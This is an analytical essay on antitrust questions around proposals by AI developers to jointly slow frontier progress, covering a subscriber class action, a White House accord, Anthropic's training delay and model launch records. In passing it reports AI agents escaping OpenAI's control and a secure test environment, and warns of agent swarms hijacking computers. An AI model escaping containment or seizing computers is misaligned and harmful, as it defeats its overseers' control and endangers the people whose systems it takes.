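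In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that escaped OpenAI's control could hijack computers across the internet. He thought slowing down might give safety researchers an extra year or two before models became that dangerous.

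He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the second step would have rivals agree on how fast to compete, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were "legally challenging". He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would be useful if fear of losing customers is what stops developers from being careful, but a cartel also lets its members hold back without losing customers to each other.

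A slowdown would also help whoever was ahead. A rival three months behind the leader would need six months to reach the leader's current level if everyone worked at half speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. But the commercial motive is less clear than it looks, because a leader that is pulling away from its rivals gives up the most by slowing down.

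Huamani reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. Amodei thought the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

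Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But the broad exemption that AI companies later sought, as Law360 reported, would have let them coordinate the slowdown itself, not just talk to each other.

The idea met strong opposition in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. President Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer is that slowing down could ruin a company if it did so alone, but a rule that slowed all of them could even raise their profits, since each could spend less on research without losing customers to the others. A company would have reason to ask for such a rule whether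 it wanted to be careful or to collude.

### What the subscribers say they are losing

On 18 September four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in the case, Buist v. Anthropic, want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and a court order. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down without an exemption from Congress, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for an exemption.

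Their economic theory is that slower improvement restricts output, much as an ordinary cartel does by selling fewer units at a higher price. Subscribers might pay the same price as before but get a worse model than competition would have given them.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and the service is worth $30 a month to a subscriber at the start. Competition would raise that value by 5% a month, but the developers agree to slow down and it rises by only 3%. After a year the service is worth $43 a month instead of $54. The subscriber loses about $63 in value over the year, even though the price never changes.

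The theory makes economic sense, because buyers care about quality as well as price. Proving a loss would be harder. In the example, the subscriber loses only 60 cents in the first month, and the plaintiffs sued only six days after Amodei's essay. They would also have to show how fast the models would have improved without an agreement. Even METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was too rough to detect a slowdown from 5% to 3%.

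The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement comes from public statements and press reports. Stan notes that they cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating the essay as the offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

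They also argue that by talking about a waiver, the companies showed they knew they were coordinating. This is weak evidence. Suppose companies that planned to fix the pace of development would ask for a waiver 80% of the time, and companies that only wanted to compare safety tests would ask 60% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a request would raise the chance of a plan to fix the pace from 50% to only 57%. Amodei's open call for limits on speed is much stronger evidence of what he wanted, but it can't show that the others agreed to it.

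That the companies spoke in public doesn't clear them either, as the airlines' public talk of "capacity discipline" suggests.

None of the four companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their most obvious economic reply is that praising an essay isn't the same as agreeing to a rate of progress. They could also say, with some truth, that subscribers benefit from safer models, but most of the people a disaster would harm don't subscribe.

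A court might not be able to count the benefit to those people. One of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce doubted that judges may weigh safety against a loss of competition, and cited the Supreme Court's ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The engineers had defended their ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from unsafe buildings. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a judge would consider only the effect on competition and would reject even a cartel that made society better off, like the one in the earlier example of a product that harms outsiders.

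Other experts in the group suggested that developers ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge a specific plan. This process would suit a joint test of dangerous capabilities better than a general promise to slow down, because the developers would have to describe exactly what they planned to do.

### An accord and a six-week delay

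On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

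These commitments cover how carefully a company checks its work and don't limit how fast its models may improve. That is probably why Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders disliked the idea of a common pace, could join. The new standards should do little harm to competition as long as each company is free to exceed them and to say so.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still wanted to limit the speed of development, but the essay focused on what Congress could require and what Anthropic could do alone. Such a law would avoid the main antitrust problem, because rivals wouldn't be setting the limit themselves.

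Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

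Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals haven't stopped.

If the delay also postponed useful capabilities by three days, the subscriber in the example would lose about $2.40 over a year, compared with $63 under the pact. The pause on releases could cost subscribers more, because they cannot use a finished model until the pause ends, even if the company's research barely slows down.

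A company that delays on its own isn't colluding, but it could be inviting others to follow, much as one petrol station raises its price and waits to see what the rest do. Anthropic's announcement would be a poor invitation because it told competitors they could expect it to resume training in January. That date was for training rather than a launch, but in the earlier game between two developers with finished models, naming a date gave the rival a date to beat.

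### Terms, cheating and punishment

The public record shows little sign that the developers settled on terms, watched for cheating or arranged any punishment.

Amodei's first essay didn't say how fast progress should be, how much computing power a developer could use or when anyone should launch. Altman welcomed a federal safety framework, which is different from a speed limit, and Musk distrusted a joint supervisory body. In laboratory experiments, talking raised prices mainly when every member of a group explicitly accepted a plan, whereas these four executives publicly accepted only that there was a problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might have gone further during their weeks of private work, or they might have discussed only test methods. Agendas and messages from those weeks would be far better evidence than the executives' online posts.

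Cheating on a pact about training is harder to see than an early launch. Embedded evaluators could eventually help rivals spot it, but Karpf doubts that evaluators will be independent. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the developer's own staff earn may soon apply for a job there, and Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accountants, Arthur Andersen. Karpf worries that such evaluators won't protect the public. If that's right, they wouldn't be much use to a cartel either, because rivals couldn't trust them to report a breach.

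Nobody announced a penalty for going too fast. The natural penalty would be for the other companies to speed up again, which they wouldn't need to announce. The lack of visible retaliation doesn't prove much either, because in the basic model of collusion the threat of retaliation deters all cheating and no firm has to carry it out. Whether firms retaliate only becomes informative once one of them has done something the others would have regarded as cheating.

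### What the companies did

Company announcements, together with reports by Artificial Analysis, The Next Web and The Rundown AI, give this partial record of launches after the first essay appeared or shortly before:

| When in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 12 October | Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |
| Late October | Mistral | Large 4 (open-weight) |
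| By 9 November | Meta | Muse Ember |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 1 December | Amazon | Ergo (open-weight) |

Two of the companies that the subscribers accuse of slowing down launched new flagship models within about eight days of each other. In the game with finished models, two developers that can match each other this quickly do better by holding back, but neither company did. This is some evidence against a tacit agreement to delay releases, though it isn't conclusive, because developers that had agreed on a launch date would also launch close together. The launches also provide little evidence about training, because the models on sale in November came largely from decisions the companies made before September.

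Musk was still talking like a competitor. According to the International Business Times, he said on 10 November that his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months. Such a public promise would be odd from a member of a pact to slow down, though Musk could have been boasting.

The companies outside the alleged pact weren't an immediate threat to it. Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its general index of ability, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Customers who needed the best model couldn't simply have moved to Meta if the leaders had slowed for a few months. A longer slowdown would have given Meta and the Chinese developers time to catch up, so the leaders would have had reason to keep any pact short or bring the others into it.

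New models kept making AI cheaper. Muse Ember scored 36 on the same index and cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. OpenAI sold Sol as a cheaper alternative to Astra. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier years. But most of the cheap models came from companies outside the alleged pact, and none of them shows what happened to prices at the top of the market.

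### Telling collusion from caution

Developers that delay at the same time may be colluding, or they may have separately found the same danger. One way to tell is to look at what happened before each delay. A cautious developer waits because it found a problem in testing, and resumes once it has fixed it. OpenAI did something like this in September, when, according to Fortune, it said that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time.

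A developer that delays a launch for profit waits only while its rivals could quickly match it. One that is competing but wants to be careful tends to wait when it has a long lead, because the lead gives it time to test. The most suspicious delays would therefore be those that lasted longest when rivals could match a launch most quickly, and that ended without any developer having fixed a problem.

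Anthropic's delay is hard to classify. No incident prompted it, and it came three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranked first. A leader might well act this way because it was using its advantage to be careful, or because it privately expected its rivals to wait too. Knowing what Anthropic's staff did with the six weeks would help tell these explanations apart, and an embedded evaluator could report that without revealing anything about the next model.

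Prices are another clue to whether developers are colluding. If they all delayed out of caution and still competed on price, prices should stay level or fall. If prices rose while everyone delayed, collusion would be more likely, although a shortage of computing power could also raise prices.

List prices will probably change too slowly to show this. At the rate of change in the OpenRouter data, a closed model's price had only about an 11% chance of changing in the 13 weeks from early September to early December. An observer should therefore expect unchanged list prices whether or not these companies are colluding. Discounts for large customers would be more revealing, as would subscribers' daily usage limits, which a company can tighten without changing the price.

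The clearest evidence would come from how the other developers responded if one stopped holding back. Suppose OpenAI launched a much better model while Anthropic was still holding its own back. If Anthropic kept to its safety plan, that would suggest caution. If it abandoned the plan at once, it might be retaliating, or it might fear losing customers. It would look more like collusion if all the developers rushed out models or cut prices for a few months and then slowed down together again, with no new safety finding to explain either change. Price wars in Green and Porter's model begin and end this way.
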